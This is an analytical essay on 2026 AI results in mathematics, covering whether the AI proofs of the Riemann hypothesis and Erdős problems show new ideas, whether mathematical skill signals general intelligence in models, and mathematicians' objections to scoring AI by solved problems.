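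Anyone with algebra software can check both properties, but neither shows how Claude found the formula. It might have adapted a known near miss, searched through many formulas or noticed a structure others had overlooked. To know which it did, mathematicians would need the record of the search, or at least an explanation of why the formula works.

Erdős problem 1 raises the same difficulty. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has this property and a smaller maximum than 1, 2, 4 and 8, so repeated doubling isn't the best way to keep the numbers small. By the late 1990s, mathematicians had brought the largest of n numbers down to about 22% of 2^n, a much weaker result than GPT-6 Astra's.

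Bloom chose the problem for FrontierMath Erdős partly because he thought a solution to any problem on the list would very probably contain important new ideas. That makes novelty more likely here, but he made the prediction before seeing the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work.

An AI result that contradicts the published literature can be evidence against simple retrieval. Quanta Magazine describes another result publicized by Alpöge, an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Whatever part AI played in finding the object, a system that only repeated what it had read would have repeated the paper's mistake.

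### The ideas in the Riemann proof

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 may contain a new method, but it is the hardest of these results to judge. Alpöge released it only as Lean code. The written version was apparently unreadable, and he joked that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as about 60,000 pages.

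The general plan is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The hypothesis places certain zeros of the zeta function on a single line. The proof adds up prime numbers with chosen weights and shows that the total stays below an upper bound throughout very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would push the total above that bound, so there can't be one. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros on the left.

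Any new method is therefore probably in the estimate that provides the ceiling. It uses *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to x, the proof links about √x of these lifts in a chain, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. The approach descends from one Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge steered the work toward this analogy, and Claude suggested the length of the chain. The individual lifts were already known, but a chain that gets longer as x grows may count as a new technique.

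Experts have been careful so far. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the release, that the proof seemed to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of work that connects number theory with symmetry. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

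In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador sorted the steps in the code of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were the highest of the five. This fits the idea that the proof is a very broad recombination of known methods. But an automatic process assigned the fields, mostly from file names and the names of results. A formal proof also has to include any background theory that Lean's library lacks, so it may include steps from many fields for reasons that have little to do with its main idea.

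Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, concludes that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and contrasts this with Tao's earlier predictions. In October Tao had said, wrongly, that the problem needed something beyond current AI. But in March he had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. A proof that makes such a connection would fit the March prediction rather well.

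Human versions of the proof are still incomplete. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide, reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright. It also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also doesn't prove the key arithmetic bound. Until someone explains that bound, it will be hard to say whether the long chain is a powerful new method or a clumsy version of a familiar one.

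The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), suggests that the AI proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, AlphaGo's famous surprise against Lee Sedol. Go players could study Move 37 immediately, whereas any equivalent in the Riemann proof is somewhere in 17 million lines of code. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that AI proofs like this one give people no insight. That is a reasonable complaint about the proof's present value, but a proof can contain a new idea that nobody has understood yet.

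### The argument that models only reuse patterns

The skeptical argument has three parts:

1. The training data contains the methods.
2. The AI solutions use those methods.
3. Therefore no general reasoning took place.

Leading models have trained on an enormous amount of published mathematics, and the main ingredients of the unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs were in print. But a model may not use a method it has trained on when it is needed. On First Proof's Problem 3, ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that the reviewers considered new, but it missed the connection to a well-known conjecture that would have led it to a relevant published result.

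The second premise is also largely true of the cases experts have examined, with the Riemann proof as a possible exception. But the conclusion follows from the two premises only if we also assume that combining known methods requires no reasoning.

Using known methods can require reasoning, and most published proofs by human mathematicians rely on them. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem with tools that other number theorists had spent decades developing, and part of the strategy came from earlier work by Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture by completing a program that Richard Hamilton had begun. Both added important ideas of their own, but a large part of each achievement was knowing which existing tools to use and how to make them work together.

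A rough calculation shows why the choice of methods matters. Suppose there are 1,000 known methods and a proof needs ten of them in the right order, which gives 10^30 possible sequences. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Even at one token per sequence, they could have tested only about one in eight billion billion, so they must have been extremely good at guessing which sequences were worth trying.

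Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it got its August 2026 result about zeta zeros. Copying an answer wouldn't involve that kind of search, but 650 is also a tiny number compared with the possible arguments, which is a problem for Zador's comparison of Claude's approach with Deep Blue's brute-force search. Claude's guesses probably come from patterns in earlier proofs, but so does much of an experienced mathematician's intuition.

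A better objection is that models have an unfair advantage in breadth of knowledge. Two fields may go unconnected for decades because hardly anyone knows both well. A model trained on both may need only a fairly small step to connect them. This could explain much of the unit distance result. It explains the solution to Problem 5 less well, because the people who set the problem had already used the crucial lemma themselves.

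Gangloff (2026) makes a more limited argument in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. He accepts that models can search for objects and transfer methods between fields, but suspects that they can't invent a new kind of object. His main example is Évariste Galois. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula of the usual kind solves every fifth-degree equation, but it remained unclear why some of them can be solved this way. Galois answered this with a concept that no list of solved equations would have produced. He attached to each equation a group, the set of ways to rearrange its solutions without disturbing the relations between them, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved with such a formula.

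Gangloff argues that if models only recombine existing building blocks, such concepts are out of their reach however much computing power they have. He says he infers this premise from the pattern of results so far and has not proved it. That pattern has since become less clear. When he wrote in August 2026, many of the best-known results were examples or constructions, such as better arrangements of points. The quasi-Riemann and Riemann proofs instead establish something about every zero of a function, but neither has yet given mathematicians a new theory comparable to Galois's.

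The boundary between combining known ideas and inventing new ones isn't sharp in human work either. Another of Gangloff's examples is entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai redefined it in the 1950s to tell apart abstract systems that mathematicians had been unable to distinguish. One could call this a new mathematical concept or a brilliant transfer of an old physical one, so a standard of invention that AI can never meet might also exclude their work.

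### Tests that withhold the idea

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed testing this more directly by withholding a theory from a system and seeing whether the system rebuilds it. For example, testers might train a model only on text that doesn't mention groups, then ask it which fifth-degree equations can be solved. A model that came up with groups, or something that served the same purpose, would have done much more than recombine methods it had seen.

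No leading model appears to have taken such a test, and it would be difficult to run. Groups appear throughout modern mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science, and even a text that never uses the word may contain notation or exercises that depend on the concept. Testers could instead use only texts written before Galois, but there are far fewer of those, and a model trained on them might fail simply because it was weak. Testers would also have to avoid hints, since asking the model to study the rearrangements of an equation's solutions would give away much of the idea.

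A more recent or more specialized theory would be easier to remove, since fewer texts depend on it, but rediscovering it would be less impressive. The company that trained the model would probably have to cooperate, because outsiders can't remove anything from the training data of GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

First Proof is closer to a small version of Sarnak's test. Its contributors withheld short proofs instead of whole theories, so referees could see whether a system had found the same idea, a different one or none. Besides the new arguments for Problems 3 and 5, Abouzaid and colleagues report that a solution to Problem 9 differed from the human one. On Guth's geometry problem, ProofCouncil made real progress beyond the published literature and found some of the ideas in Guth's proof, but one reviewer said it missed "the most novel idea in the solution".

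That result comes from one problem and one system from May 2026. The organizers published the solutions in June, so a newer model that solves Guth's problem might only be reproducing the published answer.

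## Whether solving mathematics measures general intelligence

A system can find a new idea in mathematics and still be bad at everything else. Claiming that a solved problem shows general intelligence therefore assumes that skill at mathematics comes with skill at other things. That assumption is usually reasonable for people, but whether it is reasonable for AI depends on facts about the models, some of which researchers have begun to measure.

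### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The system solved a hard mathematical problem.
2. Solving that problem takes strong mathematical reasoning.
3. Systems with strong mathematical reasoning are usually good at most other intellectual tasks.
4. So the system is probably generally intelligent.

Step 1 holds for the famous results of 2026, provided "the system" includes the harness, the computing budget and, for the Riemann hypothesis, months of guidance from an expert. An ability that depends on this support may not carry over to tasks done without it.

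Step 2 is open to a logical objection. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that you can't tell from a correct answer how the system got it, just as you can't tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but a system that passes isn't necessarily generally intelligent. Logicians call the mistake of concluding that it is "affirming the consequent".

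One of Roitblat's examples is a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it? A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that the missing corners are the same color, while every domino covers one square of each color, so the dominoes can't fit. Both methods give the answer "no", but the color argument also works for much larger boards, where trying every arrangement would take far too long. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell which method produced it.

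The objection rules out certainty, but a success can still be good evidence if the other explanations are unlikely. A tester can make them less likely by asking for a full proof and choosing a problem with no published answer. Roitblat also wrote in early 2025 that models would be unable to solve problems that need an insight nobody has yet had, but the results of 2026 have made that claim out of date. For a problem like Navier–Stokes, step 2 is fairly safe if "mathematical reasoning" means finding long, valid arguments by any mechanism.

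The conclusion in step 4 can mean two things. Dhar and colleagues distinguish "generality", which is good performance across a wide range of tasks, from "realism", the belief that a single inner property called intelligence explains that performance. A model that learned a thousand skills separately would be general without having that property.

### Why the argument works better for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that later research has confirmed this across many tests and cultures. A single shared factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and it helps predict job performance, education and health.

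Even so, the argument gives only a probability. If ten tests share a factor that explains half the variation, the correlation between any two of them is about 0.45 on average. About one person in 740 reaches a level of mathematical ability three standard deviations above the mean. On another test with that correlation, the best guess is that someone at this level will beat about 91% of people, but there is still roughly a 7% chance of a below-average score.

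Roitblat notes that when psychologists give someone an intelligence test, they assume that the person has human intelligence and ask only how much. A vocabulary test, for example, can give a rough sign of a child's ability because children have to learn words from experience. The same test would be useless for a language model because its developers choose its vocabulary.

For step 3 to hold for AI, models that are better at mathematics must also tend to be better at other tasks. The best ones must be good at those tasks, since a model can outperform its rivals at a task and still do it badly. The link must also still hold when models are specially trained in mathematics, because companies train them this way.

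Step 3 also requires a system's failures to be concentrated among the harder tasks. Dhar and colleagues describe a curve that shows how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Two systems that each solve half of all tasks have the same average score but can have very different curves. One might solve nearly all the easier tasks and fail at nearly all the harder ones, while the other has successes and failures at every level. If the first system solves a very hard problem, it can probably do almost anything easier, but the second could solve the same problem and still be unable to read a bus timetable.

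### How researchers extract a common factor

Researchers look for an AI version of *g* by treating benchmarks as test questions and models as test-takers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses this approach, stresses that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive.

Suppose researchers have scores for 100 models on five benchmarks. They first rescale the scores so that each benchmark has an average of zero and the same spread. Then they find the weighted average of the five scores that varies most from model to model, called the *first principal component*. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would capture 20% of the variation, no more than a single benchmark does. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would capture 60%, and with correlations of 0.9 it would capture 92%. A related method, factor analysis, separates out the variation unique to each benchmark, so its percentages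 often refer only to the variation that the benchmarks share.

The main factor tends to be stronger in AI models than in people. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac found a dominant factor across 591 models. Krakauer found one in a much smaller group of models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in data from a public leaderboard. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard.

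| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | 12 | 74.5% of the shared variation |

Kearns's own data gave a similar result. According to Zhu, an ordinary factor analysis of those scores produced one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation.

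Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached the question from the other side. They assumed that one number could describe each model and checked how well this worked. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and α is 1, it should score 73%.

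Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because they come from the same scores used to fit it. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering test and worse on a test that involved images. Ho and colleagues don't claim to have discovered a single ability, and they write that one number can't fully describe a model.

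A harder test is whether the number predicts something outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by the time they take a person. When they fitted the relationship on some models and tested it on others, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. FrontierMath alone explained 97%. That would be excellent evidence for step 3 with a larger sample, but it came from only about ten models.

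Zhu found something similar for benchmarks modeled on paid work, such as banking support. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the differences between models on these benchmarks. Some of those other scores also came from work benchmarks, so academic tests alone might predict less.

These studies are good evidence that a model that outscores other models on one benchmark will usually outscore them on other benchmarks too. They don't show that the best models are good at everything. Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on mathematics, and 1%, 2% and 3% on planning a trip. The correlation is perfect and a single factor explains all the variation, but the best model fails at 97% of the trips.

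### What mathematics tests share with other tests

Krakauer's data suggest that mathematics tests can fail the basic check of construct validity, which is that they correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. After he removed the effect of newer models scoring higher, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, correlated most strongly with a programming test (0.90) rather than with MATH, a set of competition problems. MATH correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, while GSM8K's correlation with that exam was only 0.47.

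One explanation is that GSM8K and the programming test both reward careful work through routine steps, while MATH and GPQA Diamond reward longer reasoning. With only 19 models, the grouping could easily change. Krakauer also removed the main factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialization that the factor had masked. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 for any set of models. His average was −0.24, so the negative average isn't evidence of specialization, although the pattern of which tests still correlate positively may be.

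An earlier study had a similar problem with labels. According to Kearns, Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found a factor they named "Reasoning". It covered GSM8K and MATH, but also BBQ, a test of social bias in a model's answers.

If mathematics tests mostly measure what other benchmarks measure, a high mathematics score is some evidence of wider ability. But it is then no better evidence than a high score on another good exam, despite the prestige of mathematics.

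### Size, date and training effort

A strong common factor doesn't have to come from one ability. If researchers gave a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a running race to children aged 4 to 16, the older children would do better at all three. A factor analysis would therefore find a strong common factor, which would mostly be age. Among children who were all exactly 10, vocabulary would predict running speed only very weakly.

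Larger language models usually do better on almost every benchmark, so size can affect their scores much as age affects people's, though people have no comparable design setting. Kearns argues that a standard factor analysis doesn't account for size and therefore ends up measuring it. According to Zhu, Kearns used each model's size to predict its scores, then analyzed only the differences between the predicted and actual scores. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

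Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used their release dates instead. The main factor correlated closely with release date. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 percentage points. In Krakauer's smaller group of models, a similar adjustment reduced the share from 90% to 77%.

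So the correlations become weaker but don't disappear, and what remains may have several sources. Leading models learn from much of the same text, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company with more money and better researchers will probably do better on all of them. Krakauer also mentions the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's old explanation of *g* in people. If each test requires many small skills, and the tests share some of them, scores will correlate even if no single ability is needed for all the tests.

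The common factor can still reflect real improvement. Children get better at most things as they grow up, and models may get better at most things as they get larger. But the explanation matters when someone raises one score by other means, because the others may not rise with it. Ten-year-olds have larger vocabularies than four-year-olds and run faster, but teaching a four-year-old more words won't make the child run faster. Similarly, a company could train a model intensively on mathematics without changing its other abilities.

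### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) uses the term "math for AI" for the hope that learning to solve mathematical problems makes a model reason better in general. Researchers can test this by training a model only on mathematics and then measuring its performance on other tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not made matching gains in other subjects. Because these models differed in many ways, they then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematical problems in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In *reinforcement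 learning*, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

| Average score on | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind the average give 51.0.)

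Imitation and reinforcement learning both made the model much better at mathematics. But imitation more than halved its score on tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised that score. Two models with nearly the same mathematics score could therefore differ greatly in how useful they were for other tasks.

The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than they look. Much of the increase came from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the untrained model scored only 10.7. In a follow-up study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same untrained model scored 54.3. In the earlier study, it may have answered many questions correctly but lost points for how it presented the answers. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning still raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, but imitation hardly changed it.

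Cheng and colleagues used mathematical problems from the earlier study to train two different models with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, before and after | Gemma 3 12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
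| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The same training often raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. Gemma gained only two points on MATH-500, so it had less improvement to carry over to other tasks, but that doesn't explain its nine-point gain in using tools. The result weakens the conclusion that gains from reinforcement learning carry over and gains from imitation don't, because carryover also depends on the model and the task.

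Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the training makes a model more likely to use strategies that work on mathematical problems, such as reducing a problem to a known formula. This preference spreads to other tasks the model treats as similar. It improves performance on tasks that need the same strategies and worsens it on tasks that need strategies the training has made rarer. To check this, they had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

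The results also suggest that the training mostly made the model more reliable. On MATH-500, a single try succeeded 73% of the time before training and 87% afterwards. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the untrained model solved 97.8% of the problems and the trained one 96.6%, so the untrained model could already solve nearly all of them occasionally. About 13% of the trained model's answers in the strategy test used an approach missing from the untrained model's 16 answers, but the untrained model might have used it in a larger sample.

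Skills can also transfer mostly in one direction. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics training raised its score on logic problems from 21% to only 30%, while logic training raised it to 98%. But logic training raised its mathematics score by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points gained from mathematics training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training text, so almost any practice at reasoning helped it use that knowledge.

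Other experiments with small models were mildly encouraging. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics maintained or slightly raised general reasoning and coding scores. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that this training preserved a more balanced set of skills than imitation did, but produced limited gains outside mathematics.

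All these models were far smaller than GPT-6 Astra or Claude, and companies train their leading models on many subjects at once, so the experiments don't show how narrow the leading models are. But they do show that a company can raise a model's mathematics score a great deal without making it better at everything, which makes step 3 unsafe when the score is the only evidence.

### Evidence of breadth

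The models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 are general-purpose systems, so their performance on other tasks is also evidence of their general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has also succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games and computer security. Leading models now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Language models' abilities extend beyond mathematics to laboratory science. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. Specialized biology models helped GPT-6 supply the sequences and choose candidates.

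AI research is another example, since a model can evidently be excellent at planning experiments without being the best at mathematics. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal test, published in October 2026, compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing budget as the best human attempt on each task. But the system built on Opus 5.5 came well behind GPT-6 Astra in First Proof's third batch.

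AI had some of this breadth before the famous proofs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could perform, though the list now seems to understate what AI can do. The tasks included fluent conversation in many languages, well-defined programming tasks, graduate-level exam questions, and help with research such as literature reviews.

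This is strong evidence for generality in Dhar and colleagues' sense. It doesn't depend on step 3, because it comes from testing the models directly on the other tasks. The mathematical results add to the list of things these models do well and show how high the best performance can be. Neither these results nor the rest of the list shows whether one inner ability produces all of that performance.

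### Jagged performance

A long list of successes can hide many failures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Models are much better now, but the experiment shows why users can't tell from a good average when to trust the next answer.

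People's abilities are uneven too, but people often notice and adjust. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who puts off work, gets a D on a midterm and then tries harder. It suggests that current models lack some of the abilities needed for this kind of correction. It argues that our intuitions are therefore badly wrong about how an AI system's behavior will carry over from one task to another. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the common experience of finding the same model brilliant at some times and baffling at others.

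*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows one way uneven ability can arise. The researchers built a task with two layers so that they would know every step of the correct calculation. The lower layer adds up five totals from a set of records, and the upper layer builds on those totals. Networks trained on the upper layer became nearly perfect on ordinary cases, but on specially built cases the probabilities they gave were wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. The networks had learned a patchy version of the sums in the lower layer, which explained some of the failures but not all. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, but they show that strong results on an advanced task don't guarantee a sound grasp of the basics it depends on.

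The gap is much larger in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This figure reflects the limits of robots more than those of the models that prove theorems, since a robot also needs good hands, sensors and control software. But if general intelligence includes being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a table, proving theorems can't demonstrate it.

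### Tasks without an answer key

Abilities are hardest to judge when nobody can mark the results. Roitblat calls a problem well-structured if it has a clear goal, a fixed set of allowed moves and a definite way to check the result. Chess and proving a theorem in Lean are well-structured, but protecting Venice from climate change isn't. A large part of that problem is deciding whether to build flood barriers, raise the city or cut carbon emissions, and even years later people may disagree about whether the choice was right.

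This difference affects training as well as testing. Because computers can mark mathematics, a model may be further ahead there than in tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Most benchmarks also need an answer key, so the factor analyses mostly leave such tasks out. GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which models receive a rating instead of a percentage of correct answers, is a partial exception in Zhu's data. Zhu found that the work benchmarks, including GDPval, correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. That is encouraging, but a professional task already written down is much better defined than most problems people face at work.

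Roitblat's broader complaint is that people do the difficult part, turning a messy problem into a well-defined one, and then credit the machine. He compares this to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks across the finish line. The comparison is unfair to a system that has proved a theorem experts couldn't prove for decades. But it does highlight that solving a problem doesn't test the ability to decide what is worth working on, as people did for Navier–Stokes.

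## Why many mathematicians object to scoring AI by solved problems

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a joint declaration. In the declaration, which appears in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. They object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark because they think it harms mathematics and mathematicians.

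The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. They therefore call solving problems a "tool and proxy" for understanding. They worry that companies now produce and announce verdicts of true or false too quickly for anyone to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

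Hairer (2026) reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by September 22. Support wasn't unanimous, even among Fields medallists. Timothy Gowers publicly explained why he had not signed. Jacob Tsimerman, who received the medal in July and is not among the 25, had announced that he was taking leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

### How solving came apart from understanding

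Tao had developed the argument in more detail in his August essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Solving problems is only one of the goals he lists for mathematical research. Others are developing theories and techniques, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training students and creating work of lasting beauty. Mathematicians rarely had to write such a list down, because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem meant inventing a technique that other people then learned, taught and used elsewhere. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, gave number theorists methods they have used ever since. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of overall progress.

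Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will stop working if people pursue it hard enough. Tao gives two reasons to expect this from AI. The first is that generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. The second is that the AI industry has a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. The first reason is now weaker where correctness is concerned, since a proof that passes the Lean checks is correct however it looks, but Lean can't check whether anybody has learned anything from the proof.

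*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished but not yet released a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Cheng gave the project to an AI system called Danus, which wrote an equivalent proof without access to the original. Weinreich argues that a paper used to certify that its author had worked through the mathematics and understood it completely. A paper written by Danus does not certify this about the person who ran the system.

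### Five stages from a proof to a textbook

Tao divides problem solving into five stages. Benchmarks mostly score the first two.

| Stage | What has to happen | How benchmarks treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone produces a proof | Tests that ask for a proof score this |
| Verification | Someone confirms that the proof is correct | Lean or human referees decide which proofs count |
| Explanation | Other mathematicians can follow it | First Proof's referees considered it, but bad writing alone didn't fail a correct, comprehensible proof |
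| Acceptance | Other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work | No score |
| Absorption into the standard theory | The result reaches textbooks in its most natural form | No score |

The original FrontierMath exam doesn't even test the first stage, since it asks for no proof.

Tao arrives at the later stages by asking what would go wrong without them. If the only goal were to produce solutions, most of them would be wrong. Mathematicians with public email addresses have long regularly received supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Verification removes the false proofs but still allows correct ones that nobody understands. Tao warned in August that this might soon happen with a major result, and it happened with the Riemann hypothesis in November. He suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that mathematicians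 should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete. By that standard the November proof is incomplete, though the theorem is certainly true.

Explanation is hard to score because a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao's essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao had covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He writes that he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers. A test that rewarded smooth writing might teach models to remove the signs of difficulty that help readers.

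Acceptance depends on editors and referees, who mostly work without pay. With two or three referees for each paper, as in First Proof's second batch, OpenAI's October release would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reports. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that the academic research community in US mathematics has roughly 8,000 people.

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* describes a case where it was missing. In early 2026 the start-up Math Inc. produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Its 200,000 lines contained no clean definitions that others could reuse. Members of the community around Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had spent years on the same project. They were angry because Math Inc. had built on their insights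 and taken the credit for being first, which left little reward for whoever turned the code into something useful.

Mathematicians are partly responsible for that last problem, since they decide what earns credit. Tao wants them to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and organizing results. Weinreich doubts that this will work, because checking a flood of AI-generated papers sounds "boring" rather than prestigious.

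### Questions, definitions and theories

FrontierMath, HorizonMath and First Proof all give the system a question that has already been formulated. When First Proof's founders released their first batch in February 2026, they wanted to know how well AI systems could solve research-level questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop", but mathematicians still decided what to ask.

Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks scoring AI by solved problems omits the most important part of mathematics. He describes a theorem from one of his preprints, in a subject that grew out of the algebra of braids. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the language to express it. Once he had the right definitions, the proof took only a few pages. One of those definitions later helped him prove a well-known conjecture. That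 proof made his reputation, although he considers the definitions the better work.

In Bessis's account, mathematicians gave credit for theorems and almost none for definitions. This worked because solving a big conjecture nearly always required a new concept, so a solution was a "cryptographic proof" that the solver had found one. Mathematicians also relied on problems to find new concepts. Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, has said that he cares most about definitions, but that pure thought isn't enough to find the right ones and one also needs to identify problems where progress will require a new concept. If an AI system can solve such a problem without producing a concept that anyone else can use, a solution is no longer evidence that the solver has found one.

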